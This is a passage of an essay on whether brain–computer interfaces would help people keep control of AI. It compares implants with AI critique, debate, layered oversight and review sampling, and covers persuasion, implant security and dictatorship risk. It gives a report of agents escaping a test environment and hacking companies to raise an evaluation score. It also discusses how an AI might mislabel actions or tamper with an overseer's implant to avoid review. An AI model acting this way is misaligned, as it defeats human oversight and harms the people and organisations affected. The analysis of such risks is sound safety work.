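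Researchers have so far tested stimulation from inside the skull mainly on people who already had electrodes there for medical reasons. In 2018 Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues stimulated the brains of 25 epilepsy patients when a decoder predicted that they were about to forget a word, and the patients remembered about 15 per cent more words. Two years earlier, Joshua Jacobs and colleagues had found that stimulating the hippocampus and a neighbouring region, both important for memory, made memory worse. So the place and timing of stimulation seem to matter a great deal.

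An AI researcher in her thirties may have less to gain than a 75-year-old whose memory is declining, and safety research takes much more than remembering lists of words. In *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, Gordon and Seth (2024) write that interfaces "may also hold great promise" beyond medicine, but no one can claim much more than that for implants in healthy people.

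Other ways to enhance human thinking have different limits. Stimulant drugs are available now but seem to have modest effects on well-rested people, and selecting embryos for intelligence would take decades to produce any researchers.

### Who else would get smarter

niplav objects that enhancement, even if it worked, would speed up the researchers who make AI more powerful as well as those who make it safer. If dangerous AI is ten years away and a solution to alignment is twelve, making everyone 20 per cent faster reduces these to about 8.3 and 10 years. Speeding up both by the same factor can't change their order, so the solution still arrives too late, by 20 months instead of 24.

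Giving the device only to safety researchers could help. In the same example, they would finish in ten years, just in time. niplav mentions that a company such as Neuralink might supply only alignment organisations, but it would have to turn down most of its potential customers. Smarter people might also be more likely to recognise the danger and stop. niplav is unsure about this too, since many of the people building powerful AI are already very intelligent.

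Better brain data might also directly help people build powerful AI. Bain, McCay and Singh, in *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety*, suggest it could lead to AI systems that learn from fewer examples and use less energy, which would allow more organisations to develop advanced AI. This risk would count against using neurotechnology to help align AI, as well as against using it to enhance people.

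At a two-hour workshop in January 2023, 16 researchers and other specialists compared six ways that neurotechnology might help with AI alignment, including human enhancement and using brain signals as a reward in training AI. According to *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, the approaches they thought would help most were also the ones they thought least feasible and slowest to develop. These were quick judgments about technologies that mostly don't exist, but they suggest that enhancement would not be an easy alternative to a merger.

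A convincing trial of enhancement would test skilled, healthy adults on a task close to real safety research, such as finding planted faults in an unfamiliar AI system. Their performance would have to improve for months, without getting worse at anything else important, and by more than they could gain from extra sleep or a good AI assistant. Even then, a brain interface would help with safety only if it sped up safety research more than the development of more powerful AI.

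## Ways to keep people in control without connecting them

The fifth premise is that nothing less invasive than a direct connection would keep people in control. The neuroscientist Christof Koch came close to arguing this in an essay for The Wall Street Journal. According to Scientific American's *Do We Need Brain Implants to Keep Up with Robots?*, he didn't think methods that work from outside the skull, such as magnetic stimulation, would be enough. Boosting the brain's power, he wrote, would require access to individual neurons and therefore surgery. But Koch was comparing ways of changing the brain. An overseer who can't keep up could also get help from other AI systems, make her decisions earlier, have the AI wait for her, or share the work with more people.

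These methods only have to work as well as an implant would to defeat the premise. In the earlier example of an hour's review, a perfect link in both directions let an engineer get through at most 2.4 times as much work. A method that makes her two or three times as effective without surgery would be about as good. Musk expects far more from implants, and people who agree with him will expect more from the alternatives too.

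### Having AI systems check each other

Suppose the engineer receives a change of 2,000 lines, which would take her hours to read. A second AI system, the critic, reads it first and reports that the program will charge customers twice if they double-click a button, a claim she can test in a minute.

Critique saves time because it is often easier to check an answer than to find one. Factoring 10,403 by hand takes a while, but anyone can quickly check that 101 × 103 is right. Similarly, a critic may have to search through thousands of inputs to find one that breaks a program, while the engineer only has to try that one. Critique works much better for showing that a fault exists than for showing that there are none, because a critic who finds nothing may have missed something.

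*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critique on programming problems and visual puzzles with known answers. One AI proposed a solution, a second agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. For comparison, other judges heard only the first AI defending its solution. The critic helped in three of the five combinations of models, where judges endorsed wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as without a critic. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

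In the other two combinations, the critic was hardly better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. The judges also did much less checking of their own once a critic had given its opinion, summarising that opinion when they could have tested it. These judges were AI systems, but people who follow a machine's advice without checking it make a similar mistake. With only five combinations, Elasky and colleagues can't be sure that these conditions, rather than the general ability of the models, explain when critique works.

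### Letting a person judge a debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more elaborate method called debate. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides which is right. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, an honest opponent can point to it, and the judge has to examine only that step. The method depends on false claims being harder to defend than to expose. This may not always be true, because an argument can be so tangled that even a capable opponent can't find the flaw.

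Carro, Mester and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in total for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). The questions covered ten technologies that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share who were right rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI argued for one of the answers and participants could question it, the share did not really change, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

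Debate corrected some people's mistaken beliefs, but the method was right only 57.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. That is not reliable enough for approving an AI agent's work. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but their own statistical test does not support this (p = 1.0).

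Each debate was at most about 600 words, which takes two and a half minutes to read. One person could judge perhaps 20 an hour, so a company with thousands of questions an hour would be tempted to use AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79 per cent, although the fall could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also mention a 2026 study in which training AI debaters on a weaker AI judge's verdicts made them better at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's errors.

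### Layers of overseers

An AI far more capable than any person might need several layers of oversight. People would oversee a system slightly more capable than themselves. Once they trusted it, that system would oversee a stronger one, and so on.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often this would work. They had AI systems play four games, in each of which an overseer tries to stop or see through a system that is trying to get past it. They rated the players with Elo scores, which chess players use to compare their strength. If the overseer has a score of G and its opponent has H, the overseer's chance of winning is:

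p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An opponent 400 points stronger at a game should win it ten times out of eleven. The table gives the estimated success of oversight when the opponent is 400 points ahead in *general* ability, as measured by a public ranking of AI models, and oversight uses the best number of layers for that game.

| Game | What the overseers have to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one secret killer among six players | 13.5% |
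| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge who guesses will be right half the time. In the other three games, oversight usually fails, and it fails more often as the gap in ability widens.

Every layer of oversight has to succeed, so their chances of success multiply. Suppose that skill at the oversight game rises point for point with general ability and that equally capable players are evenly matched. Overseeing a system 400 points stronger in one step then works 9 per cent of the time. With an intermediate system 200 points up, each of the two steps works 24 per cent of the time, and both work only 6 per cent of the time. If the game instead favours the overseer by 400 points, one step works 50 per cent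 of the time, while two steps work 76 per cent of the time each and 58 per cent together. In this simple model, extra layers help only if checking is easier than evading the check.

Whether greater ability makes oversight easier seems to depend on the task. In the debate game, judges improved as their general ability increased, but debaters didn't. In the programming game, greater ability helped the systems hiding faults more than the systems looking for them.

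We can't infer much about current AI systems from these percentages, because Engels and colleagues tested models from early 2025 or before and instructed them to be deceptive, which may differ from deception that arises by itself. People would also have spotted many of the hidden faults easily. The point about multiplication doesn't depend on these details, and Engels and colleagues show that it also applies over time. If each new handover had a 1 per cent chance of making people permanently lose control, and a company made one every month, the chance that people were still in control would fall to half in just under six years.

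### Who checks the checker?

If the engineer trusts a critic because another AI approved it, she also needs a reason to trust that other AI. Each AI added to check the last one raises the same problem, so the chain has to end in something a person can check for herself.

An overseer can check some of an AI critic's reports without trusting it. If the critic provides an input that breaks the program, she can run the program on that input to confirm it. But she has to trust a report that there are no problems, and most reports on good work will be of this kind. She could test the critic by planting 100 faults in old programs and counting how many it finds. This measures the critic's competence, but a dishonest critic that recognised the test could do well on it and still hide real faults later.

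Using several critics helps if they make different mistakes. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that testers mostly approved. Two such classifiers would together miss 1.2 per cent instead of 11 if their errors were independent, but two copies of the same classifier would still miss 11 per cent because they would miss the same commands. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced AI debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

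AI-assisted oversight can therefore let one person oversee more work, probably much more than 2.4 times as much when faults are easy to demonstrate. It is least reliable for AI systems much more capable than their overseers, which are the systems Musk worries about most.

### Deciding in advance

People can also set an AI's goals and limit what it can do before it starts. If the engineer gives an agent no access to the customer database, she doesn't need to search thousands of commands for one that deletes it. Software applies the limit at machine speed, as circuit breakers on stock exchanges do, and one human decision can cover a million actions.

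This fails if the AI can get around the limit. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. They were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. People had given the agents a goal and a limit in advance, but the agents got past the limit and pursued the goal in a way nobody wanted.

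Limits also cover only the dangers that someone thought of. An agent may stay within its permissions at every step and still produce a result that its owner would have refused. Tighter limits reduce this risk but make the agent ask for exceptions more often, which brings back the stream of requests that people approve without reading.

### Reviewing a sample

An organisation that can't review everything might review a random sample. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, one of them is seriously wrong, and the engineer needs three minutes to review each action. If she reviews a share s of the actions, her chance of missing all of k faults is:

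(1 − s)^k

| Share reviewed | Actions a day | Hours of work a day | Chance of missing today's fault | Days until she has a 95% chance of having seen one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 5 | 99% | 299 |
| 5% | 500 | 25 | 95% | 59 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 50 | 90% | 29 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 250 | 50% | 5 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 500 | 0% | 1 |

Checking a 1 per cent sample takes most of her working day, and she would probably need months to see her first fault. By then the agent would typically have made dozens. The table's figures also depend on her recognising every fault she looks at. If she caught only 13.6 per cent of them, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, she would need about six years to have a 95 per cent chance of catching one.

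Sampling catches common faults much better than rare ones. If one action in 100 were wrong, a 1 per cent sample would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one wrong action within three days. Sampling is therefore a good way to measure how reliable an agent usually is, but it can't be relied on to stop a rare disaster.

She could use the same five hours better by first reviewing the actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic found that about 0.8 per cent of its agents' actions appeared irreversible, which would be 80 of the 10,000. Reviewing all 80 would take four hours and leave an hour for 20 others chosen at random. If the serious fault is an irreversible action, and software correctly labels 95 per cent of such actions, she has a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. With random sampling alone, her chance was 1 per cent, and a perfect brain link would have raised it to 2.4 per cent.

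The software that labels the actions becomes the weak point, because an AI trying to avoid review would have a reason to make its actions look reversible. Reviewing the 20 random actions helps partly because it can reveal labelling mistakes, though at that rate it would catch only common ones.

### Making the machine wait

A waiting period gives people time to intervene. An organisation can let an agent's changes take effect after, say, 24 hours unless someone objects, or it can hold them until someone approves. The first rule limits the delay, but changes that nobody looks at go through without oversight. The second ensures that a person acts before any change takes effect, but work piles up, and people may approve changes without much thought to clear the queue. Both rules allow for slow human reactions, but neither reduces the number of changes to review.

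Some actions lose their value if they are delayed. A program that detects a cyberattack, for example, has to block it immediately. An organisation could let AI take such actions without waiting for approval if people can easily reverse them, and have people review them afterwards.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, such as some of those used in hiring, education and policing. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a page with the current text of the relevant article, lists what the people responsible must be able to do. They must be able to:

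- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar

When a system identifies someone remotely from features such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, border control and asylum.

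Article 14 mostly requires that people be able to intervene. Apart from the two-person rule, it doesn't require them to approve each decision or the system to wait for them. A stop button is useful only to someone who knows when to press it, as Knight Capital's staff found. Knowing about automation bias may not prevent it, since the doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken a course on it and were still affected. An agent that rewrites a company's software would also usually fall outside the high-risk category that Article 14 covers.

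The article's requirements haven't taken effect yet, although most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm VdA, the EU postponed the requirements in 2026 until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and until 2 August 2028 for those built into products. In the amending regulation, the Council of the European Union mentions delays in preparing the technical standards that companies would use to comply.

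### Slowing the whole industry

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested that if people need brain surgery merely to survive a threat from their own technology, they have perhaps made a mistake earlier. This is a good reason to look at how developers build AI before asking people to change their brains. It doesn't refute the argument for brain implants, because someone can agree that developers made a mistake and still think it is too late to undo it.

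Many people who build AI now want to be able to slow down. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They also warned that AI could advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

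The statement's signatories want the ability to slow AI development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, but they didn't ask for a pause, and they disagree about other things. OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company and said that the world may at some point need to pace AI, according to thezvi. The tools might include ways for each company or country to confirm that the others had slowed down, for example by monitoring large data centres.

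Amodei, who had signed the statement, went further on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI (September 2026), he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Two of the best-known advocates of merging with AI have therefore also supported slowing its development. The two positions are compatible, since a slower pace would leave more time to develop implants.

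Governments are divided. On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state laws on AI safety published a letter through the New York State Assembly (2026) calling on the companies to work together. They wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Later that month, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, September 2026) and said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, September 2026). His opposition is a serious obstacle because the statement asked for the US government's support.

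Even willing governments act slowly. Amodei's earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. Musk also uses a tree to illustrate how slowly people talk, but giving every legislator a faster connection to AI would do little to speed up lawmaking, which takes a long time largely because people disagree and need to negotiate.

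Slowing the development of AI also wouldn't shorten the engineer's queue, because existing systems would still produce changes as fast as before. But it would give people time to improve critics, test limits and pass laws before more capable systems arrive.

### Better tools and more people

Some of the engineer's work is slow because her tools are poor. Dictation and a screen that makes corrections easier would give her much of the benefit of a faster output link.

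A well-designed interface can also let one person direct many machines at once. The engineer Panagiotis Artemiadis built a system in which one person makes a group of drones move closer together to fit through a narrow gap, according to ASU Fulton Schools' *Elon Musk Says Humans Must Become Cyborgs to Stay Relevant*. The person controls the shape of the group, and software works out where each drone should go. The system reads commands through an EEG cap with 128 electrodes, but a joystick could presumably send the same simple command. Artemiadis rejects Musk's claim that people must become cyborgs to stay relevant. His example works because a narrow gap is easy to see and the drones have only one job, but few people could use a single shape to describe what a thousand software agents are doing.

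A company can review more of an AI's actions by hiring more reviewers. To review all 10,000 actions in the sampling example, it would need 63 people working eight hours a day, or 26 if they had perfect brain links. Employing the extra 37 people would be expensive, but it is possible today and requires no surgery.

Several people can also review the same action. If each of Anthropic's testers independently had a 13.6 per cent chance of refusing a dangerous command, and one refusal was enough to stop it, about 15 testers would match the classifier's 89 per cent. In practice it would take more, because people who have all just approved fifty harmless requests are likely to miss the same dangerous one.

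How a group combines its opinions also affects its accuracy. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, the best results came from groups of human judges with weighted votes, whose accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussion could be harmful in panels of similar judges, where those in a minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one, even when the correct judges had been more confident. The opposite happened in diverse panels. An organisation that adds reviewers should therefore choose people with different backgrounds and have them record their opinions before they talk.

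Reviewers with different knowledge might even help with comprehension. Ten engineers who each specialise in a different part of a program may together understand the whole, which none of them could follow alone, though nobody knows how far this scales.

### If competitors don't wait

Advocates of connection can accept that these methods work and still doubt that anyone will keep using them. Every form of human review takes time, so a company that reviews carefully loses business to one that doesn't. "Pacing the Frontier" acknowledges this pressure, and Axios describes the companies as facing a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies might both prefer slowing down together to racing, but each gains by racing if the other slows down and falls behind by slowing down if the other races. If they can't make a binding agreement, both race. The same applies to countries. An implant would speed up the human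 reviewer instead of slowing down the machine, so a company would give up less by keeping her.

Supporters of connecting brains to AI can also argue that the methods most likely to survive competition leave people with the least to do. AI critics read the work, AI software flags actions that look risky, and an engineer approves a summary. She is formally in charge, much as a constitutional monarch signs laws that parliament has already passed. She can refuse, but she has no independent way to know when she should. After a few years, she may no longer have the skill to do the work herself. A person connected to the AI would at least take part in what it does.

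The point about competition applies to connected people as well. Suppose an AI finishes a task in 6 minutes and the engineer needs an hour to review it, so the whole job takes 66 minutes. A perfect brain link cuts her review to 25 minutes and the job to 31. A competitor that skips review needs only 6, so it is still about five times as fast. If the AI then speeds up to one minute per task, the competitor is 26 times as fast. An implant would reduce the delay from keeping a person involved, and a company that was only slightly tempted to drop her might then keep her. But there is less reason to keep her as AI improves, as The Conversation's *Merging our brains with machines won't stop the rise of the robots* also argues.

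So competitors would have to agree to keep people in charge whether or not those people were connected to AI, and an agreement to keep connected people in charge would probably be harder to reach because it would involve surgery. Companies do sometimes slow down despite competition. According to Axios, Altman said the attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause its own model training. A law such as the AI Act can also reduce competitive pressure within a market by binding every company that sells there.

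The worry that AI-assisted oversight would leave people only nominally in charge is harder to answer. An organisation could adopt every method in this section and still end up with an engineer who approves whatever she sees. But connecting her brain to an AI wouldn't obviously prevent this. If she can use only about 10 bits per second, the AI would still have to summarise a million actions for her, and she would depend on that summary as much as if she read it on a screen.

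An organisation can measure how much control a human reviewer still has over an AI's work. It can plant faults in the work and count how many she stops. It can also pick a few real cases at random each month and give people unlimited time to examine them without AI help, to see whether she would have decided differently with the full facts. If she stops almost none of the planted faults, she isn't overseeing the AI. The organisation would then have to give the AI less to do or give her more time, and it is more likely to do so if its competitors face the same test.

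## The dangers that direct connection would add

The engineer in the earlier examples can look away from her screen, but a direct connection would give the AI she oversees a route to her brain. She would also depend on a company to keep that connection safe and working for as long as she relied on it. The sixth premise is that these dangers, along with the risks of surgery, are worth accepting. If the aim is control, the most serious danger is that the AI changes her judgement, because the connection only helps if her decisions are still her own.

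### What an implant exposes and what it could change

A read-only implant records the engineer's brain activity and sends nothing back, but it may reveal things she hasn't chosen to share. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* describes Nancy Smith, a paralysed woman who played simple tunes by imagining that she was pressing piano keys. Her implants detected her intention hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried to press a key, and she felt as if the piano were playing itself. One of the implants was in the posterior parietal cortex, a region involved in planning and attention. When a user played blackjack, some neurons in that region tracked the card total, and others became active as the player decided whether to take another card.

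An AI trying to get its work approved could use signals like these to detect which explanations made the engineer doubtful, and then try different ones. Synchron says in unpublished work that its software can detect that a user has chosen the wrong option slightly before the user realises it. An AI with access to such a signal could learn which faults the engineer tends to notice. But Maryam Shanechi, an engineer, told Scientific American that implants are "not magic", because decoders can only recognise what their training data cover, and such data are hard to collect.

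Developers can also limit what a read-only implant reveals. In the study where participants only had to think a sentence for it to appear on a screen, the decoder could sometimes pick up numbers that people were silently counting. The researchers then programmed it to start only when the user imagined saying a password, "chitty chitty bang bang", which it recognised more than 98 per cent of the time. If the implant or a computer in the same room did all the decoding, it could send the AI only the words the user had confirmed. She would lose little, since the unconfirmed signals aren't things she wanted to say.

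A stimulating implant could change an overseer's state of mind directly. In 1999 Boulos-Paul Bejjani and colleagues described a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and no history of depression. When they stimulated her brain slightly below the place that relieved her symptoms, she began to cry and said she was fed up with life and everything was useless. The feeling disappeared within about 90 seconds after they switched off the current. She had described it as a judgement about her life and said nothing to suggest that an electrode had caused it.

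This was a change of mood, which is much cruder than a change of belief. Nobody knows what pattern of stimulation would make the engineer believe a particular program is safe, for the same reason nobody can send her a fact. But an AI wouldn't need to be that precise to weaken her oversight. If it could make her slightly calmer or more tired whenever she looked at its work, she would probably approve more of it, and she might think she had just become more confident.

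The obvious protection is to use implants that only read from the brain, but these can't help a reviewer take in information, which is where she most needs help. Implants that write to the brain might therefore improve her oversight the most, but they could also do it the most harm.

### Persuasion through ordinary text

An AI can change people's minds without an implant. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. The table compares the change in their ratings with the change among people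 who chatted about something unrelated to politics.

| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| The best 87 people from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 9.7 | 4.2 |

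The debaters, who included four world champions, had time to prepare and a reason to try hard. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written in their place. In the fourth experiment, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm with years of experience raising money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

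How much the AI wrote seems to explain most of its success at changing opinions. It replied in less than a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when the other side was giving them false information.

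This result counts against a wider connection between people and AI, because a narrower one removed the AI's advantage. The researchers changed speed and length together, so it isn't clear which mattered more. A reviewer could still limit both when an AI argues for its own work, which would be very easy to set up. She would get through less work, so she might do this only for important decisions.

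The experiment doesn't show that an implant would make an AI more persuasive than a screen does. Six replies of 294 words, the median number, take about seven minutes to read, or half of the 14-minute conversation. The AI gained about 4 points when it went from 12 claims to 37. If tripling the claims again added another 4 points, the AI would have to make about 114 claims in the same time, or one every seven seconds. A person who thinks at around 10 bits per second may not be able to absorb claims that fast, whether they come through a screen or an implant.

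Reviewing software also differs from discussing politics with a stranger. The engineer can test a claim by running the program, and she probably knows more about the program than the participants knew about the policies. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among better-informed people. Its effect also faded, from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 at a follow-up, usually about ten months later. But a connected person might talk to an AI all day, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would maintain or increase the effect.

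An AI can also influence people while helping them express themselves. Discussing the Neuralink participant who drafts his replies with Grok, the ethicist Nita Farahany told Scientific American that someone whose every message passes through a chatbot will gradually think more like it, because people absorb what they express. People who let an AI write their emails run a similar risk, but they can still talk to their friends without it, which the Neuralink participant can't easily do.

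### Breaking into an implant

Other people, or an AI, could also attack the device itself. The NATO Association of Canada describes possible attacks on implants that stimulate the brain, from draining the battery to altering a patient's mood, impulse control or perception of pain. The law firm Cooley (2026) calls the vulnerabilities of brain–computer interfaces theoretical and says manufacturers are building in security from the start. Calling them theoretical seems fair for the newest devices, since there are no well-known cases of anyone attacking a patient's brain–computer interface.

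Older implants have had security weaknesses, though. In 2018, Eduard Marin and colleagues reported that a widely used brain stimulator exchanged radio messages with its programming device without encrypting them or checking who had sent them. In 2017, US regulators announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers because an attacker within radio range might have been able to reprogram them. Patients had to visit a clinic to get the update. No one had reported an attack on any of these pacemakers, but the manufacturer had sold them for years before fixing the problem.

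The remedies are mostly familiar from other technology. The World Economic Forum's *The neurosecurity stack* (2025) lists encryption, digital signatures that prove where a signal came from, monitoring for unusual activity and collecting as little brain data as possible. Manufacturers could also keep the implant off the internet where possible and let users install updates without another operation.

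Keeping an implant offline is a good rule for a patient who only wants to move a cursor, but it is harder to follow if the implant's purpose is to exchange information with an AI. The most likely attacker might be the AI that the engineer is supposed to be checking. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to score better on an evaluation, and an agent that needed the engineer's approval might have a similar reason to tamper with her implant if it could gain access.

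An attacker who controls the computer on her desk can already show her false information, but she can compare its screen with another one or ask a colleague to look. If an attacker could alter her mood or attention through the connection, she might not think to check. The unconnected friend with the power to disconnect her would therefore need a switch that physically cuts the connection.

### When the company stops answering

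Second Sight, an American company, made a retinal implant called the Argus II for people who had lost their sight to a genetic disease. A camera on a pair of glasses sent a 60-pixel picture to electrodes in the eye, which helped some users see the white lines of a pedestrian crossing. In July 2019 the company told users that it would stop making the device but would support it for years to come. In March 2020 it ran out of money and laid off most of its staff without telling the users.

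*Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (Strickland and Harris, 2022) reports that more than 350 people had received the implant. The doctor of one recipient, Ross Doerr, wanted to look for a brain tumour, but Doerr couldn't find out whether an MRI scan would be safe for him. He concluded that "lifetime support means the life of the company making the promise".

People can lose brain implants they depend on when the company behind them fails. In a 2010 clinical trial, Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, received an implant that warned her of coming seizures. It changed her life, but the company then ran out of money. She and her husband tried to buy the device, but surgeons removed it. In AusDoc's *What happens when medical device companies ‘abandon’ patients with experimental brain implants?*, the ethicist Frédéric Gilbert expects more patients to lose support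 as trials fail. George Kouvas, an ethicist at the University of Basel, says such a loss can be traumatic because implants become part of their users' identities.

Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues (2026) report that trial participants routinely lose maintenance, medical follow-up and replacement parts when a study ends, even if the implant helps them, and that some then deteriorate quickly. Replacing a battery can cost more than $15,000, according to the news agency UNB, and insurers usually don't pay for experimental devices. Neurotech Reports describes two proposed remedies: a fund to which patients could apply for maintenance costs, and public insurance for devices that have clearly helped them. Either would be much easier to afford for a few hundred trial participants than for millions of healthy users.

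Many patients reasonably accept these dangers. Drew, in *Abandoned*, writes that hundreds of thousands of people benefit every day from established devices, such as cochlear implants and brain stimulators that calm Parkinson's tremors. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026), an essay on the medical use of AI in brain–computer interfaces, describes hopes for devices that let people speak again and control their surroundings. The man with ALS has far more to gain from his implant than a healthy supervisor would.

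She would also have less to lose if it failed, because she could go back to using her eyes and hands. Her employer might find it harder to go back. If the company had given her ten times as many agents to oversee because she was connected, a fault in the implant would leave nine tenths of them unsupervised until someone stopped them. The company could have the agents pause automatically whenever she lost the connection.

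### Implants and lasting dictatorship

The dangers described so far mostly threaten the person with the implant. In *A new x-risk factor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rafferty (2020) argues that brain–computer interfaces could also threaten everyone's freedom by helping dictatorships last. Rafferty (2021) later published the argument in the *Journal of Futures Studies*.

Dictators usually fall because people turn against them, either in the streets or inside the government. To prevent this, a dictator has to find opponents who hide what they think. Rafferty argues that implants that read thoughts would expose them, and that implants that stimulate the brain could punish disloyal thoughts or stop people from feeling angry at the state. Since nuclear weapons already discourage invasion, such a regime might be safe from enemies at home and abroad. Democracies would still sometimes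 become dictatorships, but the change would never be reversed, so most countries would eventually be dictatorships.

He estimates the chance of this happening to the whole world within a century by multiplying five probabilities:

| Step | Cautious estimate | Less cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Companies develop suitable implants and many people get them | 70% | 85% |
| Some governments use them to control their populations | 30% | 70% |
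| Such rule spreads worldwide | 5% | 10% |
| It reaches practically everyone | 90% | 95% |
| It lasts as long as humanity does | 90% | 95% |
| All five | 0.85% | 5.4% |

Rafferty claims only to be right within a factor of ten or so, but 90 per cent is still a strange figure to call cautious for a government that must last until humanity dies out. If that step had a 10 per cent chance instead, the total would fall to about 0.09 per cent, close to the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 0.1 per cent for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war this century.

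Several readers of the post questioned other steps in its argument. One, who had looked into the subject at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected highly capable AI to arrive before implants that can read and control minds, because AI developers don't have to experiment on living brains. He also pointed out that each person's brain represents complex thoughts in its own way, so a decoder may have to be trained separately for each citizen. Another reader asked why the regime would last forever, since dictators die and their successors may want something else. A third thought people might learn to think disloyal thoughts in ways the software would miss.

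There is some evidence for that last point. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues used a brain scanner to reconstruct the gist of stories people were listening to. The decoder needed many hours of training with a willing participant, and it did badly when participants deliberately focused on another task, such as naming animals in their heads. Today's speech implants also need cooperative users. A government could try to force people to cooperate, and better decoders may need less cooperation, but a device used that way would be very different from the one helping a man with ALS to talk.

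Readers also suggested the same technology could protect freedom. If an implant or scanner could reliably show that someone was telling the truth, soldiers could prove their loyalty to a constitution, and national leaders could prove they were keeping a treaty. This could help countries enforce an agreement to slow AI down. But each side would have to trust a machine that its rival might have learned to fool, and the decoders would be just as useful to a dictator.

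Rafferty mentions Musk's proposal and doubts that it is wise to create one such danger for a mere chance of protection from another. His figures allow a rough comparison. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 10 per cent this century. If implants added 0.85 percentage points of risk, connecting people to AI would have to remove at least 8.5 per cent of the risk from AI to offset that. Someone who thinks a connection would make people much better at controlling AI could easily accept that it would, but given the evidence on the brain and on existing implants, a reduction of that size looks like a lot to expect.

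The comparison is too harsh on a plan that connects only a few hundred supervisors, because a dictator needs implants in a large part of the population. But the aim of keeping people useful does require implants on that scale. If most people already had two-way implants so that they could keep working, a future government would only have to take over the software, without operating on anyone.

### Whether anyone could refuse

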